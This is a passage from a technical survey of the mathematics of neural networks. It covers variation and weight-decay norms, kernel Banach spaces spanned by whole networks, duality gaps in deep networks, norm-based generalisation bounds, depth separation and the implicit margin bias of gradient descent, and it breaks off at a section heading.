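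Even when a sequence of networks converges to a function that the architecture can compute, the weights may not converge. Petersen and colleagues use three neurons with incoming weight n², shifted biases, and outgoing weights 1/n, −2/n and 1/n. With ReLUs and a shift of 1, the result is a hat function of height 1/n with slopes n and −n, which converges uniformly to zero as n grows.

The weights must grow however they are chosen. If every weight of a three-neuron network is at most M in absolute value, its slope is at most 3M², so computing the nth hat requires M ≥ √(n/3). For n = 10,000, the hat is 0.0001 high, but some weight is at least 57. The weights for these nearby functions therefore eventually lie far from any fixed choice of weights for the zero function. Petersen and colleagues extend the example to deeper networks by adding layers of width one.

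The variation norm reflects the difference, since the nth hat has norm 4n. Two functions can therefore be close in value but not in any norm that bounds the slope.

### A space spanned by whole networks

Wang, Xu and Yan (2024), in *Hypothesis Spaces for Deep Learning*, start from a fixed depth and fixed widths and add what the set lacks. Let f_θ be the function that a network with weights and biases θ computes. They first take all finite sums

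c₁f_θ₁ + … + cₙf_θₙ,

where every f_θⱼ has the prescribed depth and widths. This linear span is the smallest vector space that contains the networks, and it has infinite dimension. Placed side by side, n networks form a single network with n times the width in every hidden layer.

To include limits, they replace the sum by an integral over all possible weight settings:

f(x) = ∫ f_θ(x) ρ(θ) dμ(θ).

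Here μ is a signed measure on the finite-dimensional space of weights, and the norm of f is again the least total variation. The factor ρ(θ) must shrink fast enough that ρ(θ)f_θ(x) approaches zero as the weights tend to infinity. One choice is exp(−‖θ‖²), where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all squared weights and biases. Bartolucci and colleagues used a similar factor to control distant hinges in networks with one hidden layer.

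The integrals form a reproducing kernel Banach space. Wang and colleagues prove that this space is the weak* closure of the linear span. A norm-bounded sequence of functions converges in the weak* topology exactly when its values converge at every input. The reproducing kernel is ρ(θ)f_θ(x), a function of the input x and a complete setting θ of the weights.

The representer theorem follows the same pattern as for one hidden layer, with whole networks in place of neurons. For N data points and p outputs, some exact fit of smallest norm has the form

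f(x) = Σⱼ γⱼ ρ(θⱼ) f_θⱼ(x), j = 1, …, pN,

provided that an exact fit exists and the data impose linearly independent conditions. The dual certificate is now

g(θ) = Σᵢ ρ(θ) uᵢ·f_θ(xᵢ),

where uᵢ holds one multiplier per output. As before, the sum uses only networks at which |g| reaches its bound of 1. Checking the bound means maximising |g| over all the weights of a deep network, which is a non-convex problem, so the theorem does not provide a practical training method.

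Wang and colleagues also cover fits that need not match the data exactly. If λ > 0 and the loss is lower semicontinuous (it cannot jump upwards in a limit), the problem of minimising the loss plus λ times the norm has a solution, and some solution is again a sum of at most pN networks. They do not prove that every extreme solution has this form. Some of the functions combined in their first theorem may lie outside the linear span, so they first solve the problem for measures and then convert one of its solutions back.

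### What remains of the widths

The solution usually has wider hidden layers than prescribed. For 100 data points, one output and two hidden layers of prescribed width 10, it may contain 100 networks of that size, and therefore 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer.

Wang and colleagues call the problem over the linear span "semi-equivalent" to the original one, because enlarging the set cannot increase the smallest loss. But the enlargement can reduce the loss by any amount. For the data (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the best network of width one is ½ + ½(x)₊ or its mirror image, with a total squared error of 0.5. The linear span contains |x|, which fits the data exactly. Multiplying the labels by 10 raises the best network's error to 50, while the smallest error over the span stays at zero.

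For L = 2, the linear span does not depend on the width. A network of width 1,000 is a sum of 1,000 networks of width one, and a network of width one can be written as a network of width 1,000 with 999 neurons set to zero. If ρ(θ) = exp(−‖θ‖²) and there is no output bias, the norm does not depend on the width either. Let C be half the sum of squared weights and biases. The neurons have a total mass of at most C, and ρ multiplies the network by e^(−2C). The product Ce^(−2C) is largest at C = ½, where it equals 1/(2e), and a single balanced neuron attains this value. At every width, the norm is therefore 2e ≈ 5.44 times the variation norm with biases included in weight decay.

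With two hidden layers, the first width matters at the lower end. If it is one, each network in the sum varies in only one direction, and the span contains only functions that networks with one hidden layer can compute. But with two inputs, hidden widths of 2 and 1 are enough for the span to contain every continuous function with finitely many linear pieces. As noted earlier, every such function in the plane is a combination of maxima of three affine functions. After subtracting one of the three, the maximum is

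max(0, u, v) = (v)₊ + ((u)₊ − (v)₊)₊,

which is a sum of two networks with these widths. Widths of 1,000 and 1,000 give the same linear span. For any number of inputs, the span likewise stops growing at some finite width, because *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* implies that a fixed number of neurons in two hidden layers can compute each maximum.

Beyond that point, the widths can affect only the norm, and for L > 2 the norm has a useful interpretation. Suppose that the networks have biases only in the first layer, and let C(θ) be the sum of squared weights, including these biases, divided by L. Multiplying all the weights by t multiplies the output by t^L. Optimising this scale, again with ρ(θ) = exp(−‖θ‖²), gives

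‖f‖ = (2e)^(L/2) · the infimum of Σⱼ C(θⱼ)^(L/2),

where the infimum runs over all ways of writing f as a sum of networks f_θⱼ, with limits included. The previous section used the same power L/2 to turn weight decay into a quasi-norm. Wang and colleagues' norm is thus a convex version of weight decay at fixed widths. It measures the cheapest way to assemble a function from separate networks, which is at most the cost of computing it with one.

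### Featured and generalised spaces

Two 2026 papers placed such constructions in more general frameworks. De la Higuera, Herrera and Velasco (2026), in *Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks*, ask when a reproducing kernel Banach space has a feature map that makes a theory of this type possible. They call a space featured if it is the dual of a Banach space that contains the evaluation functional at every input.

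Some reproducing kernel Banach spaces are not featured. One example is the space of continuous functions on the real line that tend to zero at infinity, with the largest absolute value as the norm. It is not a dual space, because the unit ball of a dual space always has extreme points and the unit ball of this space has none. Any function in the ball is close to zero somewhere, so adding or subtracting a small bump there gives two other functions in the ball whose average is the original.

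In a featured space, the data determine a linear functional on the span of the evaluations at the data points. An exact fit of smallest norm extends this functional to the whole predual (the space whose dual is the function space) without increasing its norm. The Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that an extension exists but gives no formula for it. Assuming that evaluation is also continuous on the predual, de la Higuera and colleagues prove that a finite sum of kernel functions is optimal exactly when it fits the data and multipliers certify its norm.

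For fixed architectures, the resulting space is of the same type as Wang and colleagues', and its kernel is a network multiplied by a decreasing factor. Wang and colleagues' theorem already guarantees a finite solution for this kernel, and the new condition can be used to test a proposed solution. The general results on featured spaces are new mathematics, but the section on networks mainly reformulates training as a problem over sums of networks.

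The authors describe this problem as equivalent to training the network, but their own example shows a difference. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and the data are

(1, −1) ↦ 2, (−1, 0) ↦ −3, (0, 1) ↦ ½.

They minimise the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the norm. Among the candidates they compare, they select

2(x₁)₊ − 3(−x₁)₊ + ½(x₂)₊,

whose objective value lies between 0.50 and 0.55, while the best alternative has 0.568. No network with two hidden neurons computes this function. Its creases along the two axes would require one neuron each, but then the slope in the x₁ direction would be zero on one side of the vertical axis, whereas here it is 3 on the left and 2 on the right. A network with a single neuron could have fitted the same data exactly, for example (2.83x₁ + 0.67x₂ + 2.83)₊ − 3, up to rounding.

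The two approaches also differ for networks with several outputs. De la Higuera and colleagues define the norm as the sum of the outputs' norms, so the training problem splits into a separate problem for each output. This describes separate networks, whereas the outputs of an ordinary network share its hidden layers. Wang and colleagues use a single measure to produce all the outputs, so the outputs share hidden layers within each network in the sum.

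*Generalized Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Felipe-Sosa, 2026) allows functions to take values in any Banach space, so a value can be, for example, a solution of a differential equation. For each x, the map f ↦ f(x) must then be a bounded operator instead of a bounded functional. Felipe-Sosa proves that each such space is a quotient of a parameter space, where parameters are treated as equal if they give the same function. The paper describes networks with one hidden layer as finite-dimensional subspaces whose dimension is the number of neurons. This holds only if the incoming weights are fixed, since otherwise (x)₊ + (−x)₊ is again a counterexample.

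For deeper networks, Felipe-Sosa considers compositions g(f(x)), which do not form a vector space. Felipe-Sosa therefore holds the inner function f fixed. The functions g(f(x)) with varying g then form a Banach space, one for each choice of f. If f(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, for example, the space contains the pyramid max(0, f(x)) and g(f(x)) for every other g in the outer space, but not x₁. Each space is provably equivalent to the outer space restricted to the values that f takes.

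This exactly describes training the last block while the earlier ones stay frozen, but not training all blocks jointly, because changing f changes the space. The norm of each space also measures only the outer function, so scaling up f can make the norm arbitrarily small, as with the unpenalised affine blocks earlier. A fair comparison between spaces has to include a penalty on f.

### The cost of sharing layers

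The dual problem for whole networks also gives a lower bound for a single network. If C(θ)^(L/2) is the penalty, multipliers are admissible when

|Σᵢ uᵢ·f_θ(xᵢ)| ≤ C(θ)^(L/2) for every θ,

and then no exact fit of the given architecture can have a penalty below Σᵢuᵢ·yᵢ. The same bound applies to sums of networks, because each term satisfies the inequality separately. Since the best sum attains the largest of these bounds, a single network attains it only if it costs no more than the best sum. Otherwise there is a duality gap.

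Deep linear networks give a simple example. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let each target equal its input. The network must compute the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1. By the formula in the previous section, the lowest cost C for a standard network is 2, and its penalty is 2^(L/2). A sum of two networks can handle the coordinates separately, each with one neuron per hidden layer and penalty 1, so the total is 2. Setting the multipliers equal to the targets proves that 2 is optimal for sums.

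| L | one standard network | two parallel networks | duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 | 2 | 30 |

In *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021), Yifei Wang, Ergen and Pilanci prove that this gap is nonzero for standard linear networks with more than two layers of weights and several outputs. The gap is zero for parallel linear and ReLU networks, in which several standard deep networks receive the same input and only their outputs are added, provided that the penalty is also changed. They also show that a standard ReLU network with L = 3 has no gap if the data matrix has rank one.

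The penalty has to change because ordinary weight decay discourages splitting a function among branches, as in the earlier example of separate and merged channels. With L = 4, splitting a function with penalty 1 equally among 100 branches increases the total penalty to 10. Raising each branch's penalty to the power L/2 before summing keeps the total at 1.

A similar difference occurs for the ReLU functions f₁ and f₂ from the previous section. At L = 4, the minimum penalty for their midpoint is 2 in a standard network but 1 with two parallel chains, each contributing ½. Convex duality therefore describes deep networks whose branches do not share hidden layers, but gives only a lower bound for standard networks.

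### Above and below N² neurons

If every hidden layer has at least N² neurons, then by Ongie and Parhi's theorem, adding more neurons cannot lower the smallest value of loss plus weight decay. The set of functions is still non-convex, and training may not reach a global minimum.

The theorem does not apply to widths below N², but the width may still have no effect there. For example, the four-point data set from the section on duality has an optimal solution with one neuron and an affine term. For L = 2, N neurons are always enough, and some data sets need nearly as many. If the labels of N points on a line alternate between 0 and 1, any exact fit has at least N − 2 kinks, and a network with one hidden layer needs a neuron for each kink.

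For deeper networks, counting weights gives a much smaller lower limit on the width. With one input, one output and three hidden layers of width K, a network has 2K² + 5K + 1 weights and biases. At K = 69 this is 9,868, so for almost every choice of labels on 10,000 data points, networks of this width cannot fit the labels exactly, even in the limit. A wider network can, so for small enough λ the optimum at width 69 is worse than the optimum over the native space. For this architecture and number of points, the width at which the constraint no longer matters for any choice of labels is therefore at least 70 and at most 100 million.

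When the width matters, the network may be unable to represent the minimiser over the native space. The fixed-width problem then has a different minimiser, and none of the norms discussed so far determines which function it is. Wang and colleagues' space contains every function the network can represent, but the minimiser over that space may be a sum of many networks.

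## Sample size, generalisation and the benefit of depth

A network that is wide enough to fit any labels can still generalise well if its norm is small, because a small norm limits how closely it can fit noise. For one hidden layer, the resulting bounds on generalisation error do not depend on the width, and for deeper networks they grow slowly with depth. But for large trained networks, the bounds are usually far too large to be informative.

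### Why the width drops out

The Rademacher complexity averages the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢf(xᵢ) over random signs sᵢ. A function with variation norm at most M is a combination Σₖ aₖφₖ of neurons with Σₖ |aₖ| ≤ M, or a limit of such combinations. For any choice of signs,

Σᵢ sᵢf(xᵢ) = Σₖ aₖ Σᵢ sᵢφₖ(xᵢ) ≤ M · maxₖ |Σᵢ sᵢφₖ(xᵢ)|.

So no combination matches the signs better than M times the best single neuron or its negative. Taking the convex hull therefore adds many functions without increasing the complexity, and the result does not depend on the number of neurons.

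It remains to bound a single neuron. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, use the following steps for neurons (w·x)₊ without biases, where ‖w‖ ≤ 1:

1. Dropping the absolute value costs at most a factor of 2, because the zero function is one of the neurons.
2. Removing the ReLU cannot lower the average, because its slope never exceeds 1. This leaves the largest value of Σᵢ sᵢ w·xᵢ, which is ‖Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ‖.
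3. The average of this length is at most √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²), because the products of different signs average to zero.

If all inputs have length at most 1, the complexity is at most 2M/√n. Offsets between −1 and 1 add at most another 2M/√n. The total bound decreases with n at the same rate as the bound B/√n for kernel methods.

To turn this into a statement about test error, take a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction. Let κ = Σₖ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖ be the path norm of a network without biases, and let the inputs have length 1. Lei and Xie's version of the classical bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such network satisfies

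test loss − training loss ≤ 4(κ + 1)/√n + 3√(ln(2(κ + 1)(κ + 2)/δ)/(2n)).

The bound contains κ + 1 instead of κ because it must hold for all path norms at once. The table lists its values for δ = 0.05. The smaller sample size is the number of ones and sevens among the MNIST training images.

| path norm κ | n = 13,007 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
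| 100 | 3.61 | 0.41 |

A bound above 1 is vacuous, since the loss cannot exceed 1. With 13,007 images, the bound is informative only up to a path norm of about 25. For κ = 10, lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 250,000 examples. These numbers do not depend on how many neurons the network has.

### Learning a function from noisy samples

The Rademacher bound does not distinguish networks from kernel methods, but the two differ in how quickly they approach an unknown function. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, consider n observations f(xᵢ) plus Gaussian noise, with inputs in the unit ball of ℝᵈ and a Radon seminorm |f|_R of at most C. Their estimator is the best least-squares fit among all functions that satisfy this limit. A sufficiently wide network with weight decay computes it at a global minimum, if the penalty weight suits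 C and the data. Its mean squared error falls at least as fast as

n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method has a faster rate in the worst case over such functions.

The exponent comes from balancing the number of bits needed to specify a function in the class against the number the data provide. By the approximation rate given earlier, an accuracy of ε requires about ε^(−2d/(d+3)) neurons. Specifying a function to that accuracy takes the same number of bits, up to logarithms. The n noisy samples provide about nε² bits for distinguishing functions that differ by ε. Equating the two bit counts and solving for ε² gives the rate.

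Linear methods, which include kernel methods with squared error, are slower. Parhi and Nowak prove that however such a method uses the inputs xᵢ, its worst-case error cannot fall faster than

n^(−3/(d+3)).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two rates compare as follows:

| d | exponent, network | exponent, linear methods at best | data needed to halve the error, network | the same for linear methods |
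|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 3.4 times | 20 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3.9 times | 2 × 10¹⁰ times |

With one input, the gap is modest, as described in the background section. At d = 10 it is large, and as d grows the network's exponent tends to ½ while the linear exponent tends to zero. The constants in both results depend on d, so the table does not give sample sizes.

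The gap arises because the class contains functions that vary sharply in a single direction, which can be any direction. A linear method smooths the data in a way that does not depend on the labels, so it cannot adapt to the direction in which f varies. Parhi and Nowak illustrate this with functions of two inputs, comparing a thin-plate spline (a kernel method) with a ReLU network. Both recover a sum of three Gaussian bumps well, but only the network does well on a triangular wave in a random direction. They tuned the penalties by hand and compared the results by eye, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but do not measure the rates.

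The good rate is partly due to the class itself. Functions with d + 1 square-integrable derivatives form a smaller space inside it, and there the exponent is (2d + 2)/(3d + 2), or 0.69 for d = 10. This exponent does not fall towards zero in high dimensions either, because the required smoothness grows with d. The variation space also contains functions that are rough in a few directions, and learning them lowers the exponent only slightly. With one input, wavelet shrinkage and locally adaptive splines attain the same rate as networks.

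### How the bounds grow with depth

The convex-hull argument also works for the layer-by-layer spaces, so we only need to consider single neurons (g)₊ with g in the ball of depth L − 1. Removing the absolute value and the ReLU reduces the problem to the previous ball and introduces a factor of 2. Repeating this step doubles the factor with each layer.

In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues proved a generalisation bound that contains the factor 2ᴸ, where L is the network's depth. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) lists later improvements. Golowich and colleagues reduced the dependence on depth to roughly √L in 2018, using a product of layer norms in place of the path norm. Barron and Klusowski proved a similar bound for the path norm in 2019. Gonon and colleagues extended these bounds to networks with biases, skip connections and pooling.

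The improvement comes from bounding the average of an exponential. If Z is the largest value of Σᵢ sᵢf(xᵢ), then for any λ > 0 the average of Z is at most (1/λ) ln of the average of exp(λZ). Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but inside the logarithm, so L layers add L ln 2 to the logarithm instead of multiplying the bound by 2ᴸ. Choosing the best λ then puts L ln 2 under a square root.

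Nakhleh and Nowak adapt the argument to their spaces. For the ReLU, the Rademacher complexity of the depth-L unit ball is at most

2C√((L ln 2 + ln(d + 1))/n),

where C depends on the input region and the limits on the first layer's weights. For d = 784, as in MNIST, the depth factors grow as follows, relative to L = 2:

| L | factor 2ᴸ | square-root bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 256 | 1.30 |
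| 100 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 3.07 |

For other activation functions, the proof also has to approximate the infinitely many rescaled versions σₛ by finitely many of them, which adds logarithmic terms. Up to logarithms, the bound still grows at most like √L if no rescaled activation has a slope above 1. The GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, which can contribute a further factor of 1.13 per layer, or about 3 in total for L = 10.

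Nakhleh and Nowak also bound the metric entropy of the balls. This is the logarithm of the number of small balls of radius ε needed to cover a class, and it determines how hard it is to reconstruct a function from noisy values. The two measures can disagree, since some classes of narrow bumps have a small Rademacher complexity but an arbitrarily large entropy. For ReLU networks and distances in L², the entropy is at most of order

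(L + ln d)/ε².

The sample size needed for the depth-L ball is at least of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), because this ball contains the ball for one hidden layer. The exponents of 1/ε in the upper and lower bounds are 2 and 1.54 for d = 10, and 2 and 1.94 for d = 100. The gap is hard to close because little is known about which functions the deeper balls add.

Balancing bits against samples turns these bounds into learning rates. An entropy of order 1/ε² corresponds to a squared error of order n^(−1/2), so for d = 10 the best exponent for the deep ball lies between 0.5 and 0.57. In the worst case, extra layers therefore slow learning only slightly if the norm stays fixed. With one input, they do not change the exponent, because of depth saturation.

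The same bounds apply to weight decay after a conversion that depends strongly on L. If the sum of squared weights in a layer averages c across the L layers, the network's path norm is at most c^(L/2). For c = 4, this limit is 4 at L = 2 and 1,024 at L = 10. The factor √L describes growth with depth at a fixed path norm, but the norm itself may grow exponentially with depth.

### Functions that need a second hidden layer

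These bounds show that depth does little harm at a fixed norm. Showing that depth helps requires functions whose norm is much smaller in a deeper network. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) found such functions and proved that this difference in norm affects how much data is needed to learn them.

Each input is a pair of independent random unit vectors x and y in ℝᵈ, and the label is

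f(x, y) = ψ(√d x·y).

Here ψ is a sawtooth that completes 3d cycles on the interval [−1, 1] and is zero outside it. The dot product of two random unit vectors is typically of size 1/√d, so the factor √d spreads its values over this interval. The labels contain no noise.

The learners fit these data with networks of unlimited width and trade the training error against the weight-decay penalty R_L, which here includes the biases. At L = 2, Parkinson and colleagues even allow the best trade-off to be chosen using the true test error. The learner's expected squared error is still at least 0.0001 with fewer than 2^(cd) samples, for some constant c > 0 and all large d. At L = 3, the learner selects the network with the smallest R_3 among those whose training error is below a fixed threshold. With high probability, it reaches any error ε using on the order of d¹⁵/ε² samples.

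The proof for L = 2 compares the cost of the true function with the cost of fitting the data. Daniely showed in 2017 that networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights need exponentially many neurons to approximate functions of this type. Parkinson and colleagues use this result to show that any good approximation to f must have a cost exponential in d. By the sampling argument from the section on the variation norm, a low-cost network of any width can be approximated by a narrow one, so a low-cost approximation to f would contradict Daniely's result.

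Fitting n random points is far cheaper. The points are usually well separated, and with probability at least ½ a network with one hidden layer fits them exactly at a cost of at most

32√2 · n^((d+3)/(d−1)),

which is close to linear in n when d is large. A learner that penalises the cost never pays more than this. Unless n is exponential in d, it therefore settles on a function that is too cheap to resemble the true one.

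A network with two hidden layers can approximate the true function at a total cost of order d^(5/2). Since ‖x + y‖² = 2 + 2x·y for unit vectors, the first hidden layer can approximate the dot product by approximating the square of each coordinate of x + y and summing the results. The second hidden layer then computes the sawtooth exactly. By a Rademacher bound, the gap between training and test error is of order M³/√n for networks of cost at most M. Keeping this gap fixed therefore requires n of order M⁶, and substituting M = d^(5/2) gives the d¹⁵ in the sample size.

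The result separates polynomial from exponential growth, but its bounds are too large to be practical, since d¹⁵ is 10¹⁵ when d = 10. Parkinson and colleagues call the bounds loose and expect the true requirement at L = 3 to be smaller.

They also prove that the reverse cannot happen in this setting. If a learner with L = 2 can learn a target from m samples, some network with one hidden layer must approximate that target at a cost polynomial in m, since otherwise the learner would again select a low-cost exact fit. Adding a layer that passes values on unchanged gives a network with L = 3 and similar cost, to which the Rademacher bound applies. The number of samples guaranteed to be enough at L = 3 is polynomial in m and d, but the power of m is about 6 for large d. If 1,000 samples are enough at L = 2, the theorem guarantees only that about 10¹⁸ are enough at L = 3. It therefore rules out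 an exponential disadvantage for the deeper network, but not a large polynomial one.

None of this contradicts the saturation result that, with one input, extra layers can at most halve the norm. If y is fixed and x moves along it, f becomes a sawtooth in one variable, and its slope changes by a total of order d^(5/2). These oscillations require a path norm of at least this order at any depth, so a second hidden layer does not substantially reduce the norm they need, but this order is only polynomial in d. The norm required at L = 2 is exponential because f oscillates with x·y, which depends on all 2d coordinates together, whereas each neuron in a first hidden layer depends on only one projection of the input.

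Nakhleh and Nowak argue that such separations rely on amplification across layers, which weight decay penalises too weakly. This explains much of the advantage of very deep networks, but not the separation between L = 2 and L = 3. At L = 3, the path norm is at most the 3/2 power of the weight-decay penalty, so it is polynomial whenever the penalty is, while at L = 2 both the penalty and the path norm remain exponential.

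A more serious limitation is that the slope of f grows like d^(3/2). Parkinson and colleagues note that such oscillatory functions may not resemble the predictors needed in practice. Nobody has proved a comparable separation for functions whose slope stays bounded as d grows, and earlier work suggests that current techniques cannot prove one. The theorem also applies to learners that find nearly optimal trade-offs, and it does not establish whether gradient descent would find such trade-offs.

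### What happens on trained networks

The main objection to norm-based bounds is that they give poor predictions for real networks. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes them as generally vacuous, sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, or impossible to compute.

Gonon and colleagues evaluated their path-norm bound on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with skip connections, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The bound was about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the observed gap between training and test error. Removing many of the weights by standard methods lowered the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude, but it was still too large to be a useful guarantee. Bounds this large are not surprising. In a plain network with L = 18 whose squared weights sum to 1,000 in each layer, weight decay limits the path norm only to 1,000⁹, or 10²⁷.

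A bound that is far too large might still rank networks correctly. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested this by changing one training setting at a time. They trained a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of the ResNet-18, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They used either stochastic gradient descent with momentum or Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. The changes barely affected the test error, but the path norm behaved very differently:

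| training method | learning rate | path norm with few images | as the number of images grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | about 10⁵ | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | does not change in one direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The path norm also kept changing after the network classified every training image correctly. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 0.01 to 1, whereas with momentum it slowly declined. In another test, Zhang and Louis replaced some labels with wrong ones. The path norm rose with the share of wrong labels at one learning rate and fell at another, so it did not reliably indicate how hard the data were.

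Part of this fragility comes from the weights, not the function. The measured path norm is only an upper bound on the function's norm. Zhang and Louis prove that, in networks whose output does not depend on the scale of certain weights, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes. The function's norm would be the same under both schedules, but there is no practical way to compute it for deep networks.

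Different training methods may also select different functions. Zhang and Louis explain the effect in linear regression, where the fit can minimise Σⱼ|wⱼ|ᵖ for some p between 1 and 2. As data accumulate, the sum Σⱼ|wⱼ| of the fitted weights keeps changing in one direction if p = 2 but levels off if p = 1.1. How one norm grows with the sample size therefore depends on which norm the algorithm minimises. They suggest, but have not proved, that the optimiser causes a similar shift in deep networks.

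One alternative in their tests, also a function-space measure but not a norm, uses the probability that a network with random weights computes a function that fits the training data. The resulting bound stayed below 1, rose with the share of wrong labels, and ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the correct order of difficulty. By construction it does not depend on the optimiser, so it is stable but cannot explain why one training method generalises better than another.

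### Measuring from the starting point

Lei and Xie respond to the objection by changing what the norm measures. Wide networks start from random weights, and gradient methods often move each weight only slightly. Since the starting weights do not depend on the data, their size says nothing about how closely the network has fitted noise. For one output, Lei and Xie therefore replace the path norm by

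Σₖ |vₖ|‖wₖ − wₖ⁰‖,

where wₖ⁰ is the value of wₖ before training. Their bound has a separate term for the outputs of the initial neurons.

Suppose a network has 262,144 hidden neurons, incoming weight vectors of length 1 and outgoing weights of size 1/512. Its ordinary path norm is 512, and the earlier formula gives a bound of about 18 for 13,007 examples. If training moves each incoming weight vector by 1/512, the path norm measured from initialisation is only 1.

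Lei and Xie trained networks with one hidden layer and between 64 and 262,144 neurons to tell ones from sevens in MNIST, and networks with up to 131,072 neurons to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The largest network had about 268 million weights. They compared several bounds on the gap between training and test loss, and only theirs stayed below 1 in every setting with all constants included. It hardly changed with the width. They also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the corresponding class, which shows that their upper bound on this complexity can be improved by at most a logarithmic factor.

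This shows that a norm-based bound need not be vacuous just because a network has far more weights than examples. However, the tasks were easy two-class problems, and a value below 1 is a weak guarantee for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The experiments also do not cover deep networks, where the bounds are loosest. The new quantity is no longer a norm of the function, because it depends on the starting weights as well as the result of training. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different bounds.

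## Which functions gradient descent selects with one hidden layer

Without weight decay, the training objective has no term that favours a small norm, but gradient descent can still select the function of smallest variation norm. This happens for very wide networks with logistic loss, under assumptions that nobody has fully verified, and for squared loss on some special data sets if the initial weights are small. On other data sets, training leads to a different fit or fails to fit the data. Most of these results concern gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps. Large steps also prevent gradient descent from converging where the loss is too sharply curved.

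### Classification and the margin

Let the labels yᵢ be 1 or −1, and let the prediction be the sign of f(x). The logistic loss of a data point is ln(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))), which is positive for every finite output. Once f classifies all the points correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by scaling f up, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the direction of a linear classifier's weights converges to the one with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ), computed for weights of length 1. This happens because the loss decays exponentially as yᵢf(xᵢ) grows. If two points have yᵢf(xᵢ) = 10 and 12, the first has about 7 times the loss of the second. After the weights double, it has about 55 times the loss, so the points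 with the smallest margin increasingly determine the gradient. Convergence is only logarithmic, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves the remaining error.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer. If gradient flow trains both layers of an infinitely wide network, the normalised limit solves

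maximise the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) over all f with variation norm at most 1.

The biases count towards the variation norm here. Although training is not convex in the weights, its limit globally maximises the margin for a given variation norm. Up to scaling, this limit is the function of smallest variation norm with yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every data point.

The theorem assumes that the initial neurons cover all directions, which a Gaussian distribution ensures. It also assumes that the normalised distribution of neurons converges, and that the relative influence of the data points on the gradient does too. Chizat and Bach list proving this convergence as an open question. The activation function must also be differentiable, which allows the squared ReLU but not the ReLU. Their partial result for the ReLU replaces the finite data set with a continuous distribution of inputs and needs a convergence assumption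 that they call "arguably too strong". Neither result gives the network width or training time required.

### Why the second layer changes the norm

If only the output weights change, the model is linear in its trainable weights, so the result of Soudry and colleagues applies directly and the limit maximises the margin in a kernel norm. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this norm is infinite for any function with fewer than about d/2 derivatives. A single ReLU neuron therefore has infinite kernel norm in high dimensions, but finite variation norm.

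A simplified model with fixed neuron directions shows how the two norms arise. It has one data point with label 1 and two neurons whose outputs at that point are 2 and 1. If only the output weights change, starting from zero, each grows at a rate proportional to its neuron's output. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 2 : 1, which gives the smallest sum of squares for a given margin.

If gradient descent trains both layers, a neuron's coefficient is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so the coefficient grows exponentially, and the first neuron's rate is twice the second's. Starting from 1 each, the coefficients reach 100 and 10, then 10,000 and 100. The second neuron's share of the total falls from 1/2 to 1/11, then to 1/101, and tends to zero. The limit therefore uses only the first neuron, which gives the smallest sum of absolute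 values of the coefficients.

When the neurons' directions are fixed and the neurons can separate the finite data set, Chizat and Bach prove convergence to the best margin at a rate of order log(t)/√t after t steps. But in high dimensions, approximating a function of small variation norm can take exponentially many fixed neurons. The full theorem lets the directions move, but no convergence rate is known for that case.

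Chizat and Bach compared training both layers with training only the output layer, using ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. The first two input coordinates came from nine discs of radius 1/8 on a 3 × 3 grid, and each disc had a random class. The remaining coordinates were uniform noise. With two-dimensional inputs, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth ones. They then varied the number of examples with the input dimension fixed at 15, and varied the dimension with 256 examples, averaging over 20 runs. Training both layers gave the lower test error.

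Their generalisation bound is also better for the variation norm than for the kernel norm. It grows with the ratio of the data's radius to the distance between the classes, raised to a power of about (r + 3)/2, where r is the number of directions that suffice to separate the classes. For the variation norm, r is 2 here, so the power is about 2.5. For the kernel norm, they can prove the bound only with r = d, which gives a power of about 9 for d = 15. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the kernel method must do worse, but the experiments suggest that it does.

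### The scale of the initial weights

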